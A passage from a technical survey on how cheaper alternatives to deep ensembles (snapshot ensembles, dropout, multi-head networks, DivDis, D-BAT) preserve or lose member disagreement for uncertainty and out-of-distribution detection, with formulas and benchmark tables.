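This makes the size of dropout's disagreement hard to interpret, but the ranking of inputs by disagreement may be affected much less, as it was in Kirsch's experiment with widening networks.

### Snapshots from a cyclic learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. It normally falls during training, so that the network settles into a minimum, a set of weights from which small changes only make the error worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, lower the rate quickly, save a copy of the network when it has settled, and then raise the rate abruptly to push the weights out of the minimum. They repeat this M times in one training run. With T training steps in all, the learning rate at step t is

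α(t) = (α₀ / 2) · [cos(π · mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / ⌈T/M⌉) + 1]

Each cycle lasts ⌈T/M⌉ steps (T/M rounded up), and the mod term counts the steps since the current cycle began. The learning rate starts each cycle at α₀, when the cosine is 1, falls to α₀/2 halfway through, and ends close to zero. In a typical experiment, Huang and colleagues trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) in six cycles, which gave one snapshot every 50 epochs. The final prediction is the average of the predictions from all the snapshots or only the last few.

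Training six members therefore takes no more computation than training one ordinary network, but each snapshot is a complete network with its own weights. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, compared eight snapshots with a single network. Training took the same time, but prediction took eight times as long and storage was eight times as large, the same increases as for a deep ensemble of eight.

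Huang and colleagues included two controls with the same training budget. One saved evenly spaced copies of the network from a run with an ordinary learning rate. The other restarted from new random weights at the beginning of each cycle, which amounts to a deep ensemble of briefly trained networks. The error rates below are for DenseNet-40, a 40-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, a harder, 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10.

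| Method, with a budget of 300 epochs | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| Single network | 24.42% |
| Six copies from an ordinary run | 24.63% |
| Six new random starts, 50 epochs each | 22.51% |
| Six cyclic snapshots (α₀ = 0.2) | 21.93% |

The copies from an ordinary run gave no improvement, so the gain depends on the cycles. The new random starts did almost as well as the snapshots, even though each network had only a sixth of the usual training, and they did better than the snapshots when the training budget was large enough. This suggests that snapshots do better on a small budget because each one builds on the earlier cycles and is a better network, rather than because they differ more. Huang and colleagues also found that the snapshot ensemble did about as well as an ensemble of two fully trained independent networks.

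Splitting a fixed training budget into more snapshots does not always help. On ImageNet, with 90 epochs, two snapshots lowered the error from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three lowered it only to 23.96%. Huang and colleagues suspect that 30-epoch cycles were too short for the network to converge on so large a dataset. Large training runs, where saving compute matters most, may therefore yield very few useful snapshots.

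Huang and colleagues report, as evidence of diversity, that the predicted probabilities of cyclic snapshots correlated less with each other than those of the last three copies from an ordinary run. They also blended the weights of the final snapshot with those of each earlier one in varying proportions. For most pairs, the error rose at intermediate blends, a sign that the two snapshots lay in different minima. Both tests compare snapshots with ordinary copies, not with independently trained networks. Vieira and colleagues found with graph networks that different minima do not guarantee different predictions.

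*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) introduced a related method, fast geometric ensembling, which also uses a cyclic learning rate. The method is based on the finding that a path of low error through weight space can connect two separately trained networks. *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling* (2023) describes both methods as collecting ensemble members along such paths.

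The paths do contain different functions. Fort and colleagues built one between two independently trained networks and found that the predictions changed along it while accuracy stayed fairly constant. It is less clear how far along such a path a short run from a single trained network gets. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) extended the idea from paths to whole regions of low error, which they find by training for a few more epochs from a trained network. They report better accuracy, calibration and robustness to dataset shift than deep ensembles, but none of these measures disagreement.

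### The 2019 benchmark

Researchers at first compared these methods by the quality of their final predictions. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large benchmark of methods including dropout and deep ensembles of ten networks on images, text and advertising data. They applied 16 types of corruption to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, each at five intensities. The methods were about equally well calibrated under mild corruption, but deep ensembles were better calibrated than the others under heavier corruption. Deep ensembles also had the highest accuracy on the corrupted images.

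Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the feature detectors in each layer) in the single network and the dropout network to check whether the ensembles did better only because they had more weights. The extra filters did not help under medium or heavy corruption. The wide network in later work by Abe and colleagues matched a small ensemble on images without heavy corruption.

The benchmark became standard evidence for deep ensembles, but all its measures were based on the final prediction, so it did not test disagreement. Among the CIFAR-10 models, a single network with temperature scaling had the highest entropy on images of house numbers.

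### Disagreement at equal accuracy

Fort and colleagues tried to explain the benchmark results by examining the predictions of individual ensemble members. They used three networks on CIFAR-10. Two plain image networks, SmallCNN and MediumCNN, reached 64% and 71% accuracy, and ResNet20v1 reached 90%. They repeated some of the experiments with ResNet20v1 on CIFAR-100 and with the larger ResNet50v2 on ImageNet.

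Starting from one trained network, they generated variants in four ways:

- Dropout samples used random masks, with a different dropout rate each time.
- Random-direction samples moved the weights some distance along a randomly chosen line.
- Diagonal Gaussian samples drew each weight separately, with the average and spread it had shown in the last steps of training.
- Low-rank Gaussian samples varied the weights together, along the few directions in which they had moved most during those steps.

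Each variant then became a point on a graph that Fort and colleagues call the diversity–accuracy plane. One axis shows the variant's accuracy. The other shows how often its label differs from the original network's, divided by the variant's error rate. Two idealised curves mark the limits. The upper one describes two classifiers whose mistakes are unrelated. The lower one describes a copy of the original network in which someone has changed labels at random. If the original has accuracy a*, the copy has accuracy a and there are C classes, the share of changed labels is

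D = (C − 1)(a* − a) / (C a* − 1)

Suppose the original is 90% accurate on ten classes and the copy is 85% accurate. Then D is about 5.6%, and dividing by the copy's error rate of 15% gives 0.38. Two models with these accuracies would give 1.56 if their mistakes were unrelated. The lower limit is zero when the accuracies are equal, because random changes to a good classifier's labels always lower its accuracy. The lower curve shows how much disagreement random changes alone can produce for a given loss of accuracy.

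On every dataset tested, independently trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than any of the four kinds of variant. The variants could disagree more with the original only by becoming less accurate. Independent networks still fell short of the upper limit, so even they share some mistakes. The gap between independent networks and variants was wider on harder data and with more powerful networks.

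The dropout comparison has a weakness because Fort and colleagues mention training with dropout only for SmallCNN and MediumCNN. If ResNet20v1 was trained without it, applying random masks at test time would impair the network's performance. But the smaller networks, which were trained with dropout, showed the same pattern.

The variants did better than pure noise. For ResNet20v1 on CIFAR-100, Fort and colleagues fitted a curve in which a right label changes with probability p and a wrong label with the higher probability p^0.22. When 5% of the right labels change, about 52% of the wrong ones do. The disagreement falls disproportionately on images that the original network gets wrong, so it can serve as a warning of errors. But the labels that change probably belong to images on which the network was already unsure, in which case its own confidence gives much the same warning. Small changes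 to one network are less likely to reveal the inputs on which independent networks confidently contradict each other.

### How much survives under shift

Fort and colleagues also measured how much the members of each ensemble differ. They drew five samples with each method and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence among them, using MediumCNN for the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C. Independent networks had the highest divergence, and the gap between them and the other methods grew with the intensity of the corruption. The results on house numbers followed the same trend.

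| Source of the five members | Divergence on SVHN | Share of the independent runs' value |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training runs | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions | 0.155 | 40% |
| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 9% |

The 40% figure for random directions may be too high. In the experiments that combined samples into ensembles, Fort and colleagues accepted samples with validation accuracy as low as 65%, and the disagreement measure does not correct for less accurate models disagreeing more.

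Fort and colleagues give no figure for dropout on house numbers. In the more recent ResNet-18 experiments of Zamyatin and colleagues, dropout had about 59% of the deep ensemble's mutual information on ordinary test images, 50% on heavily corrupted images and 44% on house numbers. Dropout's disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs, so it can serve as a warning. But it rises less than the deep ensemble's, so a comparison on ordinary test images alone would overstate how much of the ensemble's disagreement dropout keeps.

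### Cyclic snapshots compared with independent networks

The 40% figure for different moments in one training run comes from ordinary training, so it does not apply directly to snapshot ensembles. Huang and colleagues cycle the learning rate to make the members of a snapshot ensemble differ more.

In an appendix, Fort and colleagues tested cyclic stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that combines a cyclic learning rate with random noise in the weight updates. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 150 epochs, in three cycles of 50, and compared networks from different cycles of one run with networks from separate runs. The networks from different cycles were fairly diverse, but networks from separate runs were more diverse on both datasets, and the difference was statistically significant over four repetitions.

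Fort and colleagues suspect that the shared starting weights are responsible. When they varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately in another experiment, both made the networks' predictions differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. The order of the data mattered more at high learning rates, so snapshots could improve somewhat with a higher rate. Huang and colleagues found that snapshot ensembles usually performed better when each cycle began at a learning rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

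Thuy and Benoit trained LeNet-5, a small network with about 81,000 weights, on computer-generated images of five industrial parts, then tested eight snapshots of it on ten parts that were not in the training data. They counted how often each snapshot's label differed from the label given by the ensemble's average. Most snapshots seldom differed from the average on the new parts, but a few early ones differed often. The members of a deep ensemble of eight disagreed much more consistently.

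The snapshots came closer to the deep ensemble in total uncertainty. On the new parts, the most common total was around 0.75 bits for the snapshots and 0.95 bits for the deep ensemble. But the snapshots' uncertainty came mainly from members that were each unsure, while the deep ensemble's included substantial disagreement between members.

*Interpretable Diversity Analysis* (2023) reports that early snapshots perform worse and late ones correlate strongly. Huang and colleagues recommend averaging the latest snapshots because they are the most accurate, but this removes the members that disagree most. Keeping the early ones preserves that disagreement, though some of it comes from insufficient training. In Thuy and Benoit's experiment, the snapshot ensemble correctly classified 97.15% of images of familiar parts, compared with 97.72% for a single network and 98.53% for the deep ensemble.

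This result comes from one small network on one synthetic dataset, and Thuy and Benoit chose the number of snapshots by their likelihood on familiar data. A larger network with longer cycles might do better. Still, Fort and colleagues also report in their appendix that there is less disagreement within one run than between separate runs.

### Tasks on which the deep ensemble does worse

Dropout produces less disagreement, but that disagreement is sometimes more useful. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) reports how well each method's variance correlated with its error on generated data at three strengths of distribution shift.

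| Strength of shift | Dropout | Deep ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

According to the paper, the five networks had learned different functions under strong shift but had converged to nearly the same one under weaker shift, so their small remaining differences were unrelated to the errors. Dropout still produces variance in such cases because the masks guarantee it, but that does not explain why the variance tracked the error. One possible reason is that dropout variance grows with the size of the prediction, as in Verdoja and Kyrki's formula. If larger predictions also had larger errors in this data, variance and error would correlate even though the variance did not reflect missing knowledge.

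Independent networks can also agree on a wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms, as a fast replacement for a physical simulation. Nine had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, about half that of the dropout network in the same study. But they shared a bias. At one point on the beam, in one of the test crashes, a band of two standard deviations around their average prediction contained the simulated value only 5% of the time, when a well-calibrated band would contain it about 95% of the time.

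*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, in a discussion of similar engineering models, that neither dropout sampling nor snapshot ensembling compares a new input with the training data. The ensemble members may or may not disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so an engineer has to test this for each application.

### Masks with less overlap

Dropout samples resemble one another partly because they share many units. At a dropout rate of 0.1, any two samples share on average 90% of their active units. A higher rate reduces the overlap but makes each sample a worse predictor. Masks can do harm even at the usual rates. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reports that for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, dropout ensembles of up to 20 members did no better than deep ensembles and often did worse.

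*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) replaces dropout's random masks with a small, fixed set. The network uses the same masks in training and prediction, so each mask defines a fixed ensemble member that is trained as one. Engineers can adjust how much the masks overlap to place the ensemble anywhere between dropout and a deep ensemble, whose members share no weights. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) notes that all the masks can also run in one batch, which makes prediction faster than with dropout.

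The Masksembles paper claims uncertainty estimates comparable to those of deep ensembles. Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they tested the method. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Masksembles had a calibration error of 0.041, close to the deep ensemble's 0.034 and far below the single network's 0.164. Its accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 56.3% for the single network and 61.4% for the deep ensemble. Zhang and colleagues point out that Masksembles members still share many weights, which may limit their diversity.

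Their own method, orthogonal dropout, removes the overlap by assigning each weight of one network to only one of five subnetworks. To build a subnetwork, the procedure first trains all the weights not already assigned to an earlier one. It then scores these weights by importance, keeps the highest-scoring ones (up to a fifth of the network's weights), and trains them further on their own. All five subnetworks share a final classification layer, which stays fixed at its random starting values.

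| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 (birds) | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.5% | 73.0% | 50.1% | 56.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.4% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 56.3% |
| Masksembles | 93.8% | 73.7% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Orthogonal dropout | 95.1% | 77.7% | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 94.8% | 76.7% | 55.6% | 61.4% |

Orthogonal dropout was more accurate than the deep ensemble on all four datasets, with about a fifth of the weights. Keeping the deep ensemble's disagreement would at best produce a tie, so it can't alone explain the lead of almost six percentage points on the bird photographs. Zhang and colleagues find that pruning and the frozen final layer also act as regularisation, which reduces overfitting and can make each subnetwork a better predictor.

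These subnetworks probably still disagree more than dropout samples do, because they share no trained weights and each finishes its training alone. But the comparison covers only accuracy, likelihood and calibration on ordinary test images, so it doesn't show whether the subnetworks contradict each other on unfamiliar inputs as independent networks do. The method stores little more than one network, but unlike dropout, it requires running the whole training procedure five times.

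## Several output heads on one shared network

The members of a multi-head network share one body, called the backbone, and each has its own small output layer, called a head. This is the reverse of orthogonal dropout, which gives each member its own weights and shares only the final layer. The backbone turns an input into a list of numbers called features, and every head makes its own prediction from them. The backbone runs only once per input and a head is tiny by comparison, so thirty heads need little more computation than one. Unlike dropout sampling and snapshots, this method saves computation at prediction time as well as in training.

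Engineers also use this layout for reward models, which score language models' answers. The drawback is that no head can use information that the shared network discards.

### Networks that branch partway

Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues studied the whole range between a single network and a deep ensemble in *Why M Heads are Better than One* (2015). Their TreeNets share the first layers, then split into branches that each have their own later layers. The early layers of image networks learn simple, general patterns that vary little between networks, so storing several copies of them seems wasteful. During training, errors from all the branches are used to adjust the shared layers.

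They moved the branching point through CaffeNet, an early image network, and measured the accuracy of the averaged prediction on ImageNet.

| Layers shared by the five branches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (deep ensemble) | 59.47% |
| First convolutional layer | 59.62% |
| First two | 59.32% |
| First three | 58.39% |
| First four | 57.73% |
| All five | 55.25% |
| Whole network (single network) | 56.79% |

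Sharing one or two layers made almost no difference to accuracy. Sharing more lowered it, and with all five convolutional layers shared, the TreeNet did worse than a single network.

The results favoured TreeNets more with a second design, Network in Network. TreeNets reached about 65.5% to 65.7% accuracy at every branching point, compared with 64.08% for the deep ensemble. But each branch was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than an independently trained network, perhaps because training the early layers through several branches acts as regularisation. Averaging added 5.2 points to the 58.90% accuracy of a single independent network, but only about four to five points to the branches' roughly 61% to 62%. The TreeNets did better because their members were more accurate, and the smaller gain from averaging suggests that the branches shared more of their mistakes than the independent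 networks did.

The best of these TreeNets had only 7% fewer weights than the deep ensemble. Saving many more weights requires the branches to separate later, which leaves fewer layers that can differ between them.

The choice of loss can also remove diversity. It seems natural to train the members together on the error of their average, since the average is what the ensemble will output. If μ is the average of N members' outputs x₁ to x_N, then the gradient that member i receives is

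∂loss/∂xᵢ = (1/N) · ∂loss/∂μ

The right-hand side does not depend on i, so every member gets the same correction, whether or not it made the mistake. With four small networks on CIFAR-10, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues got 80.72% accuracy when each network had its own loss, 79.32% when they trained on the averaged raw outputs, and 77.10% when they trained on the averaged probabilities. A single network got 77.06%. They attribute part of the drop with averaged probabilities to numerical instability.

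### Why heads on a frozen backbone agree

The cheapest arrangement puts the branching point at the very end. An engineer takes a trained network, freezes its backbone and trains K new linear heads on its features, each with its own loss. This is a last-layer ensemble. The heads receive the same features, the same labels and the same kind of loss, and differ at first only in their random starting weights. (Hydra, a distillation method, gives each head a different network to imitate, so its heads have different targets.)

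In a deep ensemble, random starts are enough, because the loss of a whole network has many separate minima. A linear head on fixed features has no such choice. Take two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a head with weights w. For an input with features φ, the cross-entropy loss and its second derivative in any direction v are

loss(w) = ln[1 + exp(−y w·φ)], second derivative = p(1 − p)(v·φ)²

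where p is the probability that the head gives to one of the classes. The second derivative is never negative, so the loss is convex: it curves upwards or runs straight, and adding up the losses of many examples doesn't change that. A convex loss has no separate valleys. Huang and colleagues found that the error usually rose when they blended the weights of two snapshots, but blending two linear heads can never give a training loss above the worse of the two.

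With weight decay, there is exactly one best head, and training moves all K heads towards it. Without weight decay, some differences between the heads can remain. If the training features hardly vary in some direction, the loss is nearly flat there and each head keeps much of its starting weight. These differences can be useful, because an unfamiliar input may have unusual features in that direction. Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues had already noted that random initialization produces too little diversity in convex or shallow models.

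A second limit is that if the backbone computes the same features for two inputs, each head makes the same prediction for both, however the heads are trained. Suppose a backbone distinguishes grass from sand but discards the animal's shape. A cow on a beach then has the same features as a camel on a beach, and all the heads confidently label it "camel". Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues raise this objection to methods that rely on a pretrained backbone in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which is unrelated to Wang and Wang's paper with the same main title.

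### Two penalties against collapse

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) measured the collapse and tried to reverse it. They trained CIFARNet, a small image network, on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then froze it. They used the other five classes as near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) inputs, which resemble the training data, and images of house numbers as far-OOD inputs, which do not.

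They first trained 32 ordinary linear heads and compared the directions of their weights. Their measure is one minus the average absolute cosine between two heads, so it is 0 for parallel weights and 1 for perpendicular ones. The heads scored 0.037, so training had made them almost parallel. The convex loss is a better explanation for this than gradients shared through the backbone, which is the cause Gillis and colleagues give for collapse, because the backbone in this experiment was frozen and received no gradients.

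The first remedy adds a weight-orthonormality penalty to the loss:

Ω = [1 / K(K − 1)] · Σ cos²(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all pairs of different heads

It raised the score from 0.037 to 0.981, so the heads became nearly perpendicular, but their ability to detect unfamiliar images hardly changed. The AUROC from mutual information went from 0.646 to 0.656 on the near-OOD classes and from 0.697 to 0.685 on house numbers.

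Heads with perpendicular weights can make the same predictions. Suppose a backbone computes two features that are equal on every familiar image. One head has weights (1, 0) and uses only the first feature, while another has weights (0, 1) and uses only the second. Their outputs are identical on every familiar image, and they can disagree only on an input for which the two features differ.

The second remedy acts on what the heads compute. Each head gets a small extra layer, which turns the backbone's features into D activations before the output layer. The covariance penalty is

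Ω_cov = (1/KD) · ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²

Z is a matrix with one row for each of N training inputs and one column for each of the KD activations, with each column shifted to have a mean of zero. ZᵀZ/N contains the variances and covariances of the activations, I is the identity matrix, and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when every activation has a variance of one and no two activations are correlated. In the example with two equal features, the heads' outputs would be perfectly correlated, so a penalty of this kind would push them to become less correlated.

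The weight penalty had no effect on heads with the extra layer, because the output layer can undo whatever the penalty does to the layer below. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a measure of the difference between the heads' activations stayed at 0.015 with the weight penalty and rose to 0.520 with the covariance penalty.

Gillis and colleagues then compared ten heads of each kind with a deep ensemble of ten networks. The table gives prediction variance on familiar test images, averaged over the labels. The AUROC is based on mutual information, except for the single network, which uses the highest predicted probability.

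| CIFARNet, five classes | Prediction variance (thousandths) | Calibration error | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | none | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Ten orthonormal heads | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Ten covariance heads | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The orthonormal heads had about 0.25% of the deep ensemble's variance, and the covariance heads had 42%. The covariance penalty also closed nearly half of the gap in calibration. But the variance of the covariance heads was less predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.0045 over ten repetitions, compared with 0.0008 for the deep ensemble.

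### More disagreement and worse warnings

On this backbone, the covariance heads disagreed roughly 170 times as much as the orthonormal heads but were worse at recognising unfamiliar images (near-OOD AUROC of 0.591 versus 0.644). Even the single network's confidence did better than the covariance heads.

Heads that nearly match a deep ensemble's variance on familiar images preserve its disagreement only in the weakest sense. A penalty computed on training images can raise disagreement on familiar images first, which makes disagreement a weaker sign that an image is unfamiliar. In the experiment on digits, the covariance heads even overshot the deep ensemble, with about twice its variance on familiar digits (0.90 thousandths against 0.44), but they had a lower AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing (0.978 against 0.992).

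CIFARNet may be too weak to test the idea fairly, since on house numbers even the deep ensemble's mutual information did worse than the single network's confidence. Results were better on two stronger backbones, both trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. With 32 heads on a ResNet-18, replacing the weight penalty with the covariance penalty raised AUROC from 0.892 to 0.912 on far-OOD data and from 0.843 to 0.858 on near-OOD data. On WideResNet-28-10, far-OOD AUROC rose from 0.922 to 0.946, but the near-OOD difference was too small to be meaningful. The extra layer in the heads does not explain the gain, since heads with that layer but no penalty reached only 0.725 and 0.758 on the ResNet-18.

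Gillis and colleagues conclude that whether restored diversity improves detection depends on the quality of the features. This is consistent with the limit of a frozen backbone, since heads can only disagree usefully about differences that the features still contain. It is also consistent with their test on newsgroup posts, which used features from the small language model DistilBERT. The covariance heads did worse than the orthonormal ones on related topics in that test (0.752 against 0.773).

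But the comparison with a deep ensemble uses only the small networks, and on photographs the covariance heads beat the orthonormal ones only on the larger backbones. It is still unknown whether the heads match a deep ensemble on a backbone good enough to make their disagreement useful.

Detection on the ResNet-18 was best at a penalty weight of about 0.5. At a weight of 4, the near-OOD AUROC fell to 0.765, the far-OOD AUROC fell to 0.833, and the calibration error rose as high as 0.206, even though the measured diversity kept rising. This is probably because the two parts of the loss conflict. Heads that all predict the correct label must have correlated outputs, so beyond some point a head can become less correlated with the others only by fitting the labels less closely.

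Simpler scores did as well or better on the same ResNet-18. The disagreement of 32 covariance heads scored 0.858 on near-OOD and 0.912 on far-OOD images. The highest probability from the network's original output layer gave 0.859 and 0.909, so the extra heads added almost nothing for detection. A nearest-neighbour method, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the 50th closest training image, reached 0.887 and 0.934. Gillis and colleagues do not claim the best detection, and they point out that the nearest-neighbour method has to store and search the features of the whole training set, whereas the heads need no stored data and also return class probabilities.

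### Heads that must disagree on unlabelled images

The covariance penalty uses training images, on which all heads should give the same answer. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, apply the pressure to a second set of images instead. These have no labels and come from the conditions in which the model will work. Their method, DivDis, also trains the backbone together with the heads, so the backbone can learn a cue that ordinary training would have discarded. With fᵢ for head i, the loss is

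Σ cross-entropy(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The first term trains every head to fit the labelled data. The second is computed over pairs of heads. The third compares each head's overall mix of labels on the unlabelled images, p(ŷᵢ), with an expected mix, p(y). Without it, a head could label every unlabelled image "cow".

The mutual information I(fᵢ; fⱼ) measures how much you can infer about one head's label from the other's, over the whole unlabelled set. It differs from the mutual information that measures disagreement on a single input. DivDis reduces I(fᵢ; fⱼ) to make the heads' answers independent.

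Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. A head that uses shape and a head that uses background agree on half of these photographs, and knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so I = 0. Two heads that both use shape always agree, and I = ln 2 = 0.69. If one of them reversed its answers on the unlabelled set, they would disagree on every photograph, but I would still be 0.69, because each head's answer could still be predicted from the other's. Lee, Yao and Finn chose independence over plain disagreement because a head and its reversed copy rely on the same cue.

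"Diversify and Disambiguate" tested whether the heads find different cues in images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. In the labelled data, every image of the first class showed a zero and a car, and every image of the second class showed a one and a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. The unlabelled images combined digits and vehicles freely. The correct label depended on the vehicle, but ordinary training did no better than guessing on the free combinations. DivDis with two heads was right on more than 75% of them. Highlighting the parts of a training image behind each prediction showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph, although both gave the image the same label. This is direct evidence of preserved disagreement in its most demanding sense, that members rely on different cues.

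Independently trained networks failed a similar test by Lee, Yao and Finn, who used a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every waterbird in the labelled data appears against water and every landbird against land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the networks classified least accurately.

| Two members each | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
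| Independent networks, averaged | 34.8% |
| Independent networks, keeping the better one | 36.0% |
| DivDis, keeping the better head | 82.4% |

Keeping the better of two independent networks hardly helped, which suggests that both relied on the background. Comparing their predictions would therefore have given no warning about a waterbird on land. DivDis finds a disagreement that the deep ensemble lacks, rather than preserving the ensemble's disagreement with less compute.

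The method doesn't always find every cue that predicts the label. In another experiment, each image was a collage of a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph, and any of the four was enough to predict the training label. With four heads, the best head for each cue scored 99.4% on digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs. The photograph score was barely better than guessing, although a model that used the photographs could reach 68.7%.

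In the same experiment, an earlier method by Teney and colleagues, which makes predictors respond differently to changes in the input, did worse when the predictors shared a backbone. With 16 separate networks, it scored 72.1% on house numbers, 64.6% on clothing and 58.4% on photographs. With 16 predictors on a shared backbone, it scored between 50% and 51% on all three, and only the digits were left as a usable cue.

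### Separate models, and blur in place of new data

D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, applies similar pressure to separate models. It trains the first model in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same labelled data while contradicting the first on unlabelled images from elsewhere. For two classes, the agreement penalty on an unlabelled image is

A = −ln[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

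where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for classes 0 and 1. The bracket contains the probability that labels drawn from the two models differ. If both models give 99% to the same class, A is 3.92. If they give 99% to opposite classes, A is only 0.02.

Separate models avoid the limit of a shared backbone, because the second can learn features that the first discarded, but they lose the compute saved by sharing. D-BAT trains a whole network for every member, one after another, because training them at the same time proved unstable. It is therefore another way to obtain disagreement, but it takes at least as much compute as a deep ensemble.

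Both methods need unlabelled images that differ from the training data. Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, make such images by blurring the training data. They work on satellite photographs with spiking networks, whose units communicate in on-or-off pulses and can save energy on suitable hardware. Five heads on a frozen backbone learn the correct labels on sharp images. On blurred images, which carry no label during this training, the loss rewards their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

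loss = cross-entropy on sharp images − 0.3 × divergence on blurred images

The heads contain a hidden layer, so their loss is not convex. Anumasa and colleagues still expect heads trained with cross-entropy alone to collapse, because the heads share features, labels and an objective.

They chose blur by checking where five independently trained networks disagree. The networks' mutual information rose from 0.023 on sharp images to 0.288 under heavy blur, but only to 0.033 when the images were rotated by 90 degrees. The heads therefore learn to disagree on a kind of image on which independent networks also disagree, although nothing makes them disagree in the same way.

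The test below used UCM, a collection of aerial photographs, as unfamiliar data. The scores are AUROC values for two network designs, computed from mutual information.

| Ensemble | Spikformer | ResNet19 |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| Three backbones, five ordinary heads on each | 0.933 | 0.913 |
| Three backbones, five agree–disagree heads on each | 0.960 | 0.927 |
| One backbone, five agree–disagree heads | 0.947 | 0.908 |

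The new loss improved on ordinary heads. With three backbones, it also beat the deep ensemble of five separate networks while using about 38% fewer weights, but three separately trained backbones are already a small deep ensemble. With a single backbone, the heads scored below the five-network ensemble on all four unfamiliar datasets for both designs, though often by only about one percentage point.

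The advantage also depends on the threshold. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar satellite images, the three ResNet19 backbones with agree–disagree heads also accepted 39.5% of images from unfamiliar classes that resembled the training classes, compared with 31.2% for the deep ensemble.

### Evidence of underspecification or a search for alternatives

Ordinary training does not reward the members of a deep ensemble for disagreeing, so if two of them contradict each other on an input, such training can evidently produce either prediction. A contradiction means something different under a penalty on agreement, because training then rewards contradictions by an amount that an engineer chooses.

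In an extreme case, Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues used a loss that counts, for each image, only the error of the member that did best on it. Training five identical copies of an ImageNet network for 3,000 more steps with this loss raised the share of images that at least one copy labelled correctly from 56.9% to 72.7%, although the data were no more ambiguous than before. When they trained four networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the same loss, each network specialised in a few classes and was right on only 19% to 27% of all images. Members like these disagree constantly, mostly because none has learned the others' classes.

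DivDis and D-BAT guard against this by requiring every member to fit all the labelled data. If two heads fit that data, score equally well on held-out images and still contradict each other over the cow on the beach, the data allow both answers. The contradiction is therefore evidence of underspecification, and on Waterbirds it revealed an alternative that two independent networks had missed. It does not show how likely ordinary training is to arrive at either answer, but a deep ensemble can estimate this by repeating the training.

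The evidence is weaker if the network is very flexible. Lee, Yao and Finn state that their heads will not diverge when only one function can achieve a low training loss, but a large network can often fit its training data and still give a new image almost any label. A strong enough penalty might then make the heads disagree about an ordinary cow in a meadow. An engineer can check by applying the same penalty to new, unlabelled images similar to the training images. If the heads disagree on these too, the penalty is creating the disagreement.

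DivDis makes most sense as a search for alternatives that a person then chooses among. Its second stage picks the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, obtains their labels and keeps the head that classifies the most of these images correctly. One label was enough to choose a head in the experiment with digits and vehicles. Because this stage uses disagreement to choose which images to label, the size of the disagreement doesn't have to measure uncertainty.

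The result of the search depends on the unlabelled images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) examines both methods with different mixtures of unlabelled data and concludes that neither loss is best in every case. The deciding factor is the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled images on which the shortcut still gives the right label. The formulas show why in an example with equal numbers of cows and camels, where one head uses shape, the other uses background, and each gives 99% probability to its chosen label.

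| Share of photographs on which background gives the right label | Average D-BAT penalty | DivDis mutual information between the heads' labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 1.97 | 0 |

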